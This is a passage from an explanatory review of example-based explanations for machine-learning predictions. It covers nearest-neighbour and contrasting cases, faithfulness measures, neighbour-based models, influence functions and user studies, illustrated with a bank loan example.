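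Some of these problems are less serious if the explanation gives the model's predictions for the neighbours instead of their labels. A model without randomness gives identical inputs identical predictions, so the 16% of contradictions would have disappeared. Missing features also matter less, because they aren't in the model's input either. A driver's attitude to risk may make a prediction wrong, but it can't be why the model made that prediction if nothing in the file reflects it.

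The point about soundness is harder to answer, and the best reply is to make a weaker claim. The model refuses Q, and it also refuses A, who is close to her. Several such neighbours suggest that the model refuses most people in that region of the feature space. This claim is about the model's behaviour, and the bank can test it by running the model on more people from the region. The bank can defend telling Q that the model also refuses applicants like her, but not telling her that the model refused her because it had refused A.

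### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that can test such claims. **Consistency** is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. If the explanation is the nearest stored case p, then for a query x

consistency(x) = the share of inputs x′ with nearest case p for which f(x′) = f(x).

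The system's consistency is the average over all queries. **Sufficiency** is similar but covers every input the explanation applies to, even those that received a different explanation. For nearest neighbours, we can say that p applies to every input within some distance τ of p.

To estimate consistency, the bank could take 12 new applicants and group together those with the same nearest stored file. For each applicant, it would then calculate the share of the others in her group who got the same decision as she did, and average the 12 shares.

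| Nearest file | Refused | Approved | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 × 4/5 + 1 × 0 = 4 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 × 0 + 4 × 3/4 = 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. The applicant nearest to E counts as 0 because there is nobody to compare her with. The bank needs a baseline to judge whether 0.58 is good. If all 12 applicants had received the same file as their explanation, the estimate would be 0.47, so the neighbours in this example are only slightly informative. At a bank that refuses 95% of applicants, giving everyone the same file would score about 0.9.

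Consistency is useless as a test when neighbours are filtered by prediction. Everyone who receives A as a like neighbour was refused, so consistency is always 1. A program that showed every refused applicant a random refused file would also score 1.

Sufficiency with a distance threshold avoids this problem. The bank takes everyone within 0.5 of A, even if another file is nearer to them, and counts how many the model refuses. If the model refuses 170 of 200, A's file has a sufficiency of 0.85 as an explanation for Q. Q would probably learn more from that figure than from A's file alone.

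The same measure works for contrasting cases. Dasgupta and colleagues take the closest input with a different prediction to mean that every input closer to the query has the same prediction as the query. A retrieved contrasting case doesn't guarantee this, but the bank can sample inputs within that distance and count how many have a different prediction.

Consistency is hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. With 100,000 stored files and 1,000 new applicants, hardly any two applicants would have the same nearest file, so the estimate would be close to 0 even if the true value were 1. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if explanations never repeat, no finite sample can reliably distinguish a system with perfect consistency from one that scores 0.5. They also tested decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. The estimate was accurate after very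 few samples for a tree with 64 leaves, but took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves. The bank could reduce the problem by using a few hundred representative files as its reference set.

The scores also depend on who applies. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, the consistency of all four explanation methods they tested differed between the two. A bank that opens branches in a new region should therefore measure the scores again.

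Both measures test whether neighbours are faithful to the model's outputs, not to how it computes them. Two models that make the same predictions for everyone therefore get the same scores, even if one relies on income and the other on a postcode that correlates with it. The test with random parameters in Hanawa and colleagues' comparison goes a little further because it can detect neighbours that don't depend on what the model has learned, but it can't show that the model used the neighbours to make its prediction.

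### Letting the neighbours decide

Another answer to Dodge is to change the model so that it predicts from the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, train a network as usual and store its representations of the training data at every layer. For each new input, they find the nearest training instances at each layer and use those instances' labels to choose the class.

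The program also calculates a credibility score, which measures how well the training data support the prediction. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours with a different label. It then compares each count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training (*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, 2019).

For example, a network with three layers and ten neighbours per layer would give Q 30 neighbours. If 4 of them have a label other than "refused", and 60 of 200 calibration applicants have at least 4 neighbours that disagree with their own label, "refused" scores 60/200 = 0.30. For "approved", 26 neighbours disagree, and only 2 calibration applicants have at least that many, so it scores 0.01. The program predicts "refused" with a credibility of 0.30. This means that 30% of the calibration applicants had no more support than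 Q, so her case is fairly ordinary. It doesn't mean that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right.

Low credibility shows that the input is unlike the training data or that its neighbours disagree. Papernot and McDaniel measured a credibility below 10% on images they had rotated or otherwise transformed, and on images from classes missing from the training data. The network's own confidence on these images was between 20% and 50%.

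*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied the method to text. On five classification tasks with two kinds of network, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.1 percentage points. The paper used 75 neighbours at each of up to five layers, so as many as 375 votes can determine one prediction. A user who sees three of those 375 neighbours sees less than 1% of the basis for the decision.

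They also used the neighbours to find out which words mattered. They removed one word at a time and measured how much the share of neighbours supporting the prediction fell. On film reviews averaging about 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 when they measured the fall in the network's confidence. The shorter list is easier to read but may leave out words that mattered. When a review expressed the same opinion in several ways, removing any one word barely changed the neighbours, and the method sometimes highlighted nothing.

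#### Weighted votes

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, build the vote into training. Their network turns each input into a representation h, and every training instance votes for its label with a weight that shrinks with distance:

weight of instance i = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²).

The probability of a class is the total weight of its instances divided by the total weight of all instances. If one refused applicant is at a distance of 0.5 and one approved applicant is at a distance of 1, their weights are 0.78 and 0.37, so the probability of refusal is 68%.

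If the same two applicants were at distances of 3 and 3.5, the probability of refusal would rise to 96%, even though neither would be close. But the total weight would fall from 1.15 to about 0.0001. Card and colleagues therefore base credibility on the total weight for a class instead of its share of the weight, so an input far from all the training data gets a low score.

On eight of the nine datasets, accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than for an ordinary network of the same size. On the ninth, a dataset of forest cover types, it was 1.4 points lower. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer.

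The full explanation lists every training instance with its weight, which is too long to read. Card and colleagues checked how often the five nearest instances alone would give the same prediction as the full vote. The five matched it for 98% of loans in a lending dataset, but for only 84% of programming questions and 77% of the forest data. Using 100 instances raised the forest figure only to 83%. A designer should run this check before showing a short list, because the cases on it may favour a class that the model rejected.

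#### Wrapper boxes and EBE-DNN

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, leave the network unchanged and make predictions with a simpler classifier fitted to the representations from its penultimate layer. This classifier can be a nearest-neighbour rule, a decision tree or a set of clusters. They tested this with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the nearest-neighbour rule, accuracy changed by −0.8% to +1.0%.

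With one of the models, the nearest-neighbour rule caught about 6% fewer toxic statements than the original network, and the decision tree caught about 12% fewer. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same despite these misses, because both also raised fewer false alarms. Website operators who mainly want to remove abuse might not accept that trade-off.

Su and colleagues stress that the neighbours explain the wrapper's decisions, not the network's. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of inputs. If the bank kept making decisions with the network and used the wrapper only to explain them, Dodge's objection would apply again.

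Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar method, EBE-DNN, which can use any layer of an image classifier. They tried all 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 on three datasets. With a well-chosen layer, the nearest-neighbour vote was about as accurate as the network or better. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it matched the network at layers 16 and 19, but its accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered much less, and ten were enough. The comparison slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because users would have to choose the layer without seeing the test results.

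| Method | Data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | five text tasks, two networks | −0.4 to +0.1 points |
| Deep weighted averaging | nine datasets | −0.1 to −0.3 points on eight, −1.4 on one |
| Wrapper box with nearest neighbours | two text tasks, three language models | −0.8% to +1.0% |
| EBE-DNN | three image datasets | about equal or better at the best layers |

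These losses are small enough that a bank that must explain its decisions should at least try a model of this kind. The bank would need to keep its training data and protect the privacy of the customers in it.

### What the neighbours leave unexplained

If the bank adopted such a model, it could truthfully tell Q that A's file counted towards her refusal, but it could not explain why the model treats A as similar to her. A network with millions of parameters still computes the representations, and Card and colleagues accept that it remains hard to explain why their model gives each instance the weight it does. If the network had learned to place people from the same postcode close together, the distances would be discriminatory even though the vote based on them was fully transparent.

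Users may also read too much into what the neighbours have in common. For a photograph of a blue car, EBE-DNN retrieved ten cars, most with a similar front and six blue. Dong and colleagues conclude that the shape of the front and the visible tyres are critical to the classification and that colour is secondary. The ten cars determined the vote, but the conclusion about tyres is a guess based on looking at those cars. To test it, the researchers could cover the tyres and see whether the neighbours change.

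The representation also limits what someone can achieve by challenging the data. Su and colleagues looked for training examples whose removal would change a wrapper's decision. With the nearest-neighbour rule they always found a set that worked, but half of the sets for toxic statements contained more than 211 of the roughly 6,900 training examples. They also left the network unchanged, although it had learned its representations from the examples they removed. If C persuaded the bank to delete her file, it would no longer count in the vote, but the network would still judge similarity using representations learned partly from it.

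### Similarity and influence

Someone who wants to know which training data led to a prediction is asking about influence. Retraining the model without each instance in turn would take too long, so researchers usually estimate it with the influence function:

influence of instance i on query q = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here g_q and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training instance. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying gᵢ by H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters would move if the instance had a different weight in training, and multiplying the result by g_q estimates how that movement would change the loss on the query. With n training instances, removing instance i raises the loss on the query by about 1/n times its influence. The derivation assumes a loss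 with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, so the estimate is rougher for them.

As with the dot product of gradients, a few instances with very large gradients can dominate the results. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) corrects for this by dividing an instance's influence by ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, the size of its effect on the parameters as a whole. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and H is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. An ordinary instance with the gradient (0.2, 0.02) has an influence of 0.2, and an outlier with the gradient (1, 3) has an influence of 1. After the division, the ordinary instance scores 0.995 and the outlier 0.32. When H is the identity matrix, the ranking is the same as for gradient cosine.

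The correction makes a large difference. Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits and found the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17, so it misclassified most of them. Relative influence returned 8,582 different images, and the average probability of their correct labels was 0.93.

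They repeated this with a network that classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned Russian names such as Bakai and Nasikan, which the network had misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". These look much like the results of a neighbour search, which raises the question of how far the two methods agree.

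Barshan and colleagues compared the top-ranked images with the query's nearest neighbours under L2 distance, using lists of 1 to 20 images:

| Share of top-ranked images that were also nearest neighbours | MNIST, logistic regression | CIFAR-10, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 26–35% | 2.6–5.6% |
| Plain influence | 1.3–2.7% | 0.7–1.2% |

Even with relative influence and a simple model, about two thirds or more of the top images were not among the nearest neighbours. The low overlap on CIFAR-10 is probably due partly to L2 distance, which works badly for photographs, so neighbours in a hidden layer might overlap more.

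For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also removed single images from the MNIST training set and retrained the logistic regression. Removing the most influential image raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, and removing the nearest neighbour raised it by 0.0048 (standard error 0.0025). The nearest neighbour may therefore have had almost half the effect of the most influential image, but the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. It would be wrong to tell a user either that the nearest neighbour caused the prediction or that it had nothing to do with it.

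### Tracing a language model's output

The simplest neighbour search for language models compares words. BM25, a standard ranking formula in search engines, scores each text by the words it shares with the query. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* compares BM25 with two gradient-based methods, DataInf and LESS. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a large set of instructions, then searched about 86,600 of the training examples for the ones that best explained each of 1,000 outputs.

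They judge a set of examples by its selection relevance, which measures how well a mixture of the examples' gradients reproduces the query's gradient:

selection relevance = average ‖g_q‖² ÷ average ‖g_q − (t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ + …)‖².

The weights t can't be negative and must add up to 1. The paper reports the score in decibels, so that 0 means the examples do no better than a vector of zeros, and every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. For sets of ten examples, the scores were:

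| Selection | Selection relevance |
|---|---|
| Highest word overlap (BM25) | +22.2 dB |
| Least influential (DataInf or LESS) | −0.1 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB |
| Most influential (DataInf or LESS) | −22 to −23 dB |

Word overlap did far better than the gradient methods, which did much worse than chance. Part of this gap arises because the score penalises large gradients, which influential examples often have. If the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has the gradient (10, 0), the two point in the same direction. But the example's weight has to be 1, so the squared error is 81 and the score is −19 decibels. An example with a gradient close to zero would score about 0. The penalty may also be why the least influential examples beat random ones.

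The score of +22 decibels for word overlap is harder to dismiss, because the mixture has to match the query's gradient in both length and direction. The fit may be this close because the fine-tuning data contained near-copies of many test prompts, which a word search finds easily. Choosing a more varied set of ten from the 100 texts with the most overlap raised the score to 30, but AIDE's selection rule left it at 22.

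The researchers checked the selection relevance score by training each model for one more step on the chosen examples and measuring whether its original output became more likely. Across all sets of examples, the score had almost no correlation with this effect (0.09), but among sets that scored above 0 decibels, the correlation was 0.58. So a high score indicates that the examples support the output, but differences between low scores mean very little.

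None of this shows that the texts with the most word overlap produced the output. The paper warns that a relevant text isn't necessarily a faithful explanation, and that these texts may have had little or no influence during training. Training on a dissimilar text can also make an output more likely, and a search for similar texts would miss it. Still, a word search takes little compute and is a sensible baseline for any gradient method when the aim is to show a user a few related training examples. The paper did not test retrieval by embedding, which could also find paraphrases that share few words with the query.

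### When the corpus is too large or not public

Dodge notes that explaining a prediction with training cases requires access to the training data and permission to show those cases. For large language models, both can be missing. Even *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* searched only a tenth of the fine-tuning examples and none of the much larger pretraining text.

Searching a random tenth of a corpus gives a 10% chance of finding the nearest text and a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten nearest. A close match shows that the model had seen something similar, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because the best match may be in the other nine tenths.

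If the company doesn't publish its corpus, outsiders can search only other collections, such as public web pages. A match there shows that similar text exists and perhaps that the model could have learned from it, but not that it did. Without releasing any text, the company could at least show how unusual a query is by giving only the weights and labels of the nearest training instances, as Card and colleagues suggest.

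The claim about behaviour doesn't depend on the training data. Anyone who can run the model can collect a few thousand prompts, record its output for each and retrieve those closest to the query. If the model refuses to answer a medical question, similar questions that it did and didn't answer show where the boundary between answering and refusing lies. This is the same kind of evidence as A's and C's files, and researchers can test it in the same way.

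## What people learn from seeing neighbours

Even when neighbours accurately show how a model behaves, people can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Q might see A's file and decide that her own refusal must have been correct, which the file doesn't show. Researchers can only find out what people conclude by testing them, and few do. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, cite a survey of more than 100 methods for counterfactual explanations, of which only about 20% had been tested with users.

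The most informative tests give participants a task with a right answer, such as spotting which of a model's predictions are wrong. Many studies instead ask how helpful or convincing an explanation seems, or how much participants trust the system. High ratings can be a bad sign, because an explanation can lead people to trust a faulty model. The main risk is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones, without improving their decisions.

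### Spotting wrong predictions

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special expertise to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Each participant saw a photograph, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, which highlights part of the photograph, and another group also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Some participants saw ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 varied categories, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

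| What participants saw | Correct judgments, ImageNet | Correct judgments, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from the classifier's gradients (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from covering parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours group did significantly better than the GradCAM and main-object groups, but on dogs it did significantly worse than the group that saw only the confidence score. A likely reason is that most people know what everyday objects look like, so they notice when the neighbours show something else. Few people can tell similar dog breeds apart, so three dogs of the wrong breed may look to them just like the dog in the photograph.

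The researchers chose the photographs so that a third were classified correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third had been altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every prediction would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much examples help compared with no examples. Before each question, every participant saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images that the classifier had correctly and confidently assigned to it. The gain of 3.6 points on ImageNet is therefore the benefit of adding the nearest images to the random ones.

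#### Neighbours from several classes

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, argue that showing people neighbours from only the predicted class encourages them to trust the model too much. They cite an earlier experiment with photographs of 200 bird species, in which people who saw such neighbours accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions. If half the predictions are wrong, someone who accepts wrong ones at that rate can judge at most about 59% of all predictions correctly, even if she accepts every correct one.

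Instead of showing five neighbours from the predicted class, one can show the nearest image from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. Suppose the classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern. To a novice, five Caspian terns will all look about right. If she sees one Caspian tern, one elegant tern and three other birds, she may notice that the elegant tern is a better match. In a test with 60 people, those who saw five images from the predicted class judged 54.6% of predictions correctly, compared with 64.6% for those who saw one image from each of five classes.

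Some of this gain could come from people becoming more suspicious of every prediction, since four of the five images show a species other than the predicted one. People who simply rejected more predictions would catch more mistakes but also reject more correct answers. But another experiment suggests that the comparison provides useful information. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a program to compare each photograph with its nearest image from each of the ten most probable classes, and used the results to adjust the classifier's probabilities. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8% to 88.6%.

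#### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept to the predicted class but changed which examples people saw. They recruited 98 native English speakers to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours under Kenny and Keane's contribution method. The other saw three examples that a program chose as follows:

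1. For each class, it finds the regions of the image that matter most to the network's predictions.
2. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all the training images in that class.
3. It picks the three training images from the predicted class that are closest to the prototype in the important regions.

The formula for the last step doesn't include the query, so unless the program narrows down the candidates first, every image the network classifies as a 4 will get the same three examples. These examples are better described as typical cases than as neighbours, and they were further from the query than the ordinary neighbours.

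Participants who saw the typical examples judged 70% of the 36 readings correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the nearest neighbours, a difference of about two readings. They also took less time, averaging 12.9 seconds per reading compared with 15.7. On a five-point scale of correctness, they rated wrong readings 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group, while both groups rated correct readings about 4.3. The typical examples therefore made people more suspicious of wrong readings but not of correct ones.

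The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were. Ratings alone would not have shown the benefit. But the study had no group without examples, and because the digits were clean and centred, the result may not carry over to photographs.

The nearest neighbour of a misread digit is often a badly written example of the wrong class. An engineer can learn from such neighbours, for example that untidy zeros made a network read a 6 as a 0. A novice who only has to accept or reject the reading is likely to see a good match and wrongly accept it. Typical examples are better for novices because they show what the predicted class normally looks like.

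### Doctors reading heartbeats

Experts can compare cases in ways that novices can't. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 11 physicians and 3 final-year medical students. They thought aloud while classifying single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, with help from a neural network, as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat.

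Each participant used three displays, with 12 heartbeats on each:

- **Highlighted segments** showed the predicted class, its probability and the parts of the signal that LIME rated as most important.
- **Neighbours** showed the 50 nearest training heartbeats in the network's last hidden layer, as a row of dots in order of similarity and a chart of how many had each label. Participants could select any of the dots to see those signals drawn on top of each other.
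- **Neighbours with an editor** also let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the signal and see how the neighbours changed.

| Share of predictions that participants agreed with | Highlighted segments | Neighbours | Neighbours with an editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants accepted about three of the four wrong predictions when shown highlighted segments, and about two when shown neighbours. With neighbours, they often said they wanted more information about the patient rather than rejecting the prediction outright, which is a sensible response to an unreliable prediction.

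The recordings suggest why the highlighted segments did badly. Half the participants first leaned towards the correct class, then saw the network's wrong prediction and found reasons to agree with it. One started to call a heartbeat abnormal, noticed that the network had classified it as normal, and then justified agreeing by pointing to features of the signal that looked normal.

Participants could check the neighbours against their medical knowledge. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal and the rest had one kind of irregular beat. A participant noticed that the normal ones contained a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, but the query did not, and so rejected the majority class and got the right answer. Eight of the 14 participants reasoned about the network's uncertainty in this way.

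The study was small, and Suresh and colleagues found the participants through their own contacts. The displays differed in several ways at once, so the benefit may have come from the neighbours' signals, the chart of their labels or both. In the neighbour displays, the prediction was the most common label among the 50 neighbours, so participants saw the actual basis for it, which they wouldn't with neighbours that a separate program finds afterwards.

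In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of presenting an AI system's output to clinicians diagnosing skin lesions, and found that probabilities for each diagnosis helped more than retrieved images of similar lesions. This is compatible with the result of the heartbeat study if much of the benefit there came from the chart of labels, since 30 neighbours with one label and 20 with another give a doctor much the same information as probabilities of 60% and 40%.

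### Why contrasting cases sometimes help

In the bird experiment, images from other classes improved people's decisions. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, got a less encouraging result when they added a contrasting case to an explanation. Their 89 participants saw 12 predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system made each prediction from the most similar of 85 past cases, described by five features such as the amount drunk and the length of the visit. It explained each prediction in one of four ways:

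- the most similar case alone
- that case with a table of similarities and differences
- that case with the same comparison in words
- that case with the nearest unlike neighbour.

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how good it was, how convincing it was, and how much they would trust the system in future. Adding the nearest unlike neighbour to the most similar case lowered the rating for convincingness by about 0.3 points and the rating for trust by slightly less. The rating for goodness was also significantly lower once Gates and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the case and whether the prediction was correct. Participants still rated all four kinds of explanation positively on average.

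Other studies have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants also predicted whether drinkers were over the limit. During training, they made 40 predictions and, after each one, saw the model's answer and a contrasting case that would have got the other answer. They then predicted the model's answers for 40 new cases without help, which is a good test of learning because they had no answers to copy. They were more accurate than people who had trained without explanations.

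But in a study of blood-sugar advice that Warren and colleagues also cite, people did no better with contrasting rules or examples than with no explanation. Other researchers found that people were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether a change to the input would alter a system's recommendation. Contrasting cases require this kind of reasoning, so some people may find them tiring or confusing.

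#### Ratings and decisions

The studies most likely disagree because they measured different things. Gates and colleagues chose cases so that about half of the predictions were wrong, and they didn't tell participants which ones. It is reasonable to trust such a system less. Seeing a file from the other side of the limit reminds people that a similar drinker got the opposite answer, which makes the explanation less convincing but could also make the decision better. Gates and colleagues did not ask participants to decide which predictions were correct, so the study can't show whether decisions improved.

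A study by Doyle and colleagues, which Gates and colleagues summarise, fits this reading. The nearest unlike neighbour made little difference overall, but people found it useful when they thought the system's recommendation was wrong. Ratings and performance also seem to diverge when systems predict how business processes will unfold. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that people were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, and suggests that counterfactual explanations may improve performance but lower satisfaction. This can't be the whole answer, because the blood-sugar study measured performance and found no benefit.

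#### The number and kind of differences

Each contrast in the training experiment focused on one of five features, so people could see what had changed the answer, but the nearest unlike neighbour among 85 real cases may differ from the query in several features. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer contrasts with two or three differences, but this doesn't show that people learn more from them.

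What people learn may also depend on the kind of feature. Between training and testing, participants became more accurate on cases that depended on gender or on whether the drinker had eaten, but not on those that depended on weight, drinking time or number of drinks. Warren and colleagues therefore propose turning numerical differences into categories, so the bank might describe Q's debt as "high" and B's as "low". However, the effect of the feature did not depend on whether people had seen contrasting cases. Categories may be easier to learn about with or without an explanation, which weakens the evidence for the proposal. Warren and colleagues also tested the conversion only on datasets, not on people. Even with categories, Q would still need to know how low her debt has to be.

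#### Marking the differences

In the study by Gates and colleagues, some explanations used a table or text to show how the query differed from the most similar case. The explanation with the nearest unlike neighbour didn't, so participants had to compare three sets of features themselves. The table scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the unlike neighbour on all three ratings. But the most similar case without any comparison also scored higher than the unlike neighbour for convincingness and trust, so the lack of a stated comparison can't be the only reason the unlike neighbour scored lower.

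An experiment could separate these explanations by showing contrasting cases and like neighbours, each with and without the differences marked. It would need to record whether users decide correctly, as well as their ratings. For now, designers have more reason to include a contrasting case when users must decide whether to accept a prediction than when the aim is to reassure them.

### Estimating prices and salaries

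When a model predicts a number, users comparing two cases have to work out how much each difference affects the prediction. *Comparables XAI* uses the method of estate agents, who take the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. The program starts from a real case and changes one feature at a time until it matches the query, tracking the model's prediction at each step.

In one example, a house that sold for $600,000 is larger than the query, in worse condition and slightly further from the city centre. Reducing its floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800, improving its condition adds $2,800 and moving it closer to the centre adds $44,800, which gives an adjusted price of about $571,000. The same kind of adjustment lowers a second house's price from $710,000 to about $662,000. A weighted average of the two adjusted prices gives an estimate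 of $620,000 for the query.

The steps also let users spot odd behaviour in the model. Here it adds $44,800 for being 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to the centre, which few buyers would pay. A user who saw only the final estimate would have no reason to question it.

The same approach works for classification if the program adjusts a score instead of a price. If C rented her home instead of owning it, her score would fall from 0.61 to 0.43, and the difference in income would lower it to Q's 0.42.

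The researchers tested the method on 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. One group saw only the similar cases, and another also saw a linear model fitted to those cases. A third saw one-step adjustments that assumed a constant rate for each feature, and a fourth saw the step-by-step version. For each query, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. The researchers used the middle of the range to calculate the error.

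The step-by-step group had significantly smaller errors than the others and gave narrower ranges. It also did best on a combined score that rewards a narrow range only if it is centred near the true value, which suggests that the narrower ranges were not just overconfidence. The other three groups did about equally well, so adjusting the cases at a constant rate was no better than not adjusting them.

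It is less clear that the step-by-step group understood the model better, because the display calculated an estimate from the cases and participants could copy it. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the other methods, so people who copied them would have done better without learning anything. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant described checking whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the final figure. Another stopped opening the detailed steps after a few cases because the results had convinced him.

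The experiment measured accuracy and confidence but not reliance on wrong predictions. It could have tested this by including queries for which the calculated estimate was badly wrong and counting how many people moved away from it. Five property professionals who reviewed the method liked seeing one change at a time, but one warned that the invented houses between the real case and the query have no market price. The display should therefore label them clearly as hypothetical.

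### Designing the display

Suppose A and C have agreed to let the bank show their files, and that A repaid her earlier loan while C did not. The bank could show Q this table:

| | Q | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 (**+2**) | 41 (**+1**) |
| Debt | 12 | 13 (**+1**) | 12 |
| Housing | rents | rents | **owns** |
| Model's decision | refused | refused | approved |
| Repaid a loan? | not known | yes | no |

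#### Number of cases

Two or three cases are a sensible default for tables. In the experiment with prices and salaries, participants' errors fell when they saw two cases instead of one, didn't change significantly with a third and rose with a fourth. In the interviews, some people said they based their answers on only the closest one or two. This default may not apply to images, which people can compare at a glance. The bird experiment used five cases, and the doctors could explore 50 heartbeats because the display summarised them first.

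#### Marked differences

Marking the differences saves Q from comparing every row, which matters more when a file has fifty features instead of three. There is little direct evidence that this helps. In the study by Gates and colleagues, the table of similarities and differences did not score significantly higher than the most similar case alone, perhaps because five features are easy to compare without help. The marks can also make it look as if every difference mattered. In the table above, "+1" on C's income is as prominent as "owns", although income had almost no effect on the decision. Showing the step-by-step scores from 0.61 to 0.42 would make this clear.

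#### Labels beside predictions

Showing both the prediction and the label lets people see where the model has gone wrong on similar cases. The last two rows of the table, for example, give Q a reason to question her refusal. In the interviews about house prices, one participant noticed that the model had underestimated the prices of all the similar houses, and raised their own estimate to compensate. *Comparables XAI* also describes earlier research by Chen and colleagues, in which examples the model had got wrong led people to compare cases more carefully and to overrule both the model and their own first impression.

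*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same format for data on people's incomes, showing two nearest neighbours with the label and prediction for each. However, it prompts a language model to pretend to be a participant, and a language model's answers aren't evidence of what people would learn. A direct test would show one group of people the neighbours' labels and predictions, show another group only the predictions, and compare how many of the model's mistakes each group caught.

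Labels can also confuse people if the display doesn't explain where they came from. Some of the doctors saw nearly identical heartbeats with different labels and wondered why. The labellers had seen the heartbeats before and after each one, which were not part of the network's input. Telling the doctors this would have shown them that the network lacked information they might need.

#### Distance

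Suresh and colleagues showed the order of the neighbours but not their distances, because a distance in a hidden layer means nothing to a doctor. But a doctor can't tell from the order alone when even the first neighbour is far away. This was a problem for the rarer kinds of heartbeat. One kind made up only 2.7% of the training data, so its neighbours were often poor matches. These matches puzzled the doctors, who didn't realise that the network had seen too few similar examples.

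Percentages can also hide how good the matches are. In the example with two houses, the similarity scores are 46% and 54%. These add up to 100%, so they seem to show how much each house counts towards the estimate, not how similar it is to the query. If so, two very poor matches could get the same scores as two excellent ones. Reporting the share of past applicants who had a closer match than Q would avoid this problem.
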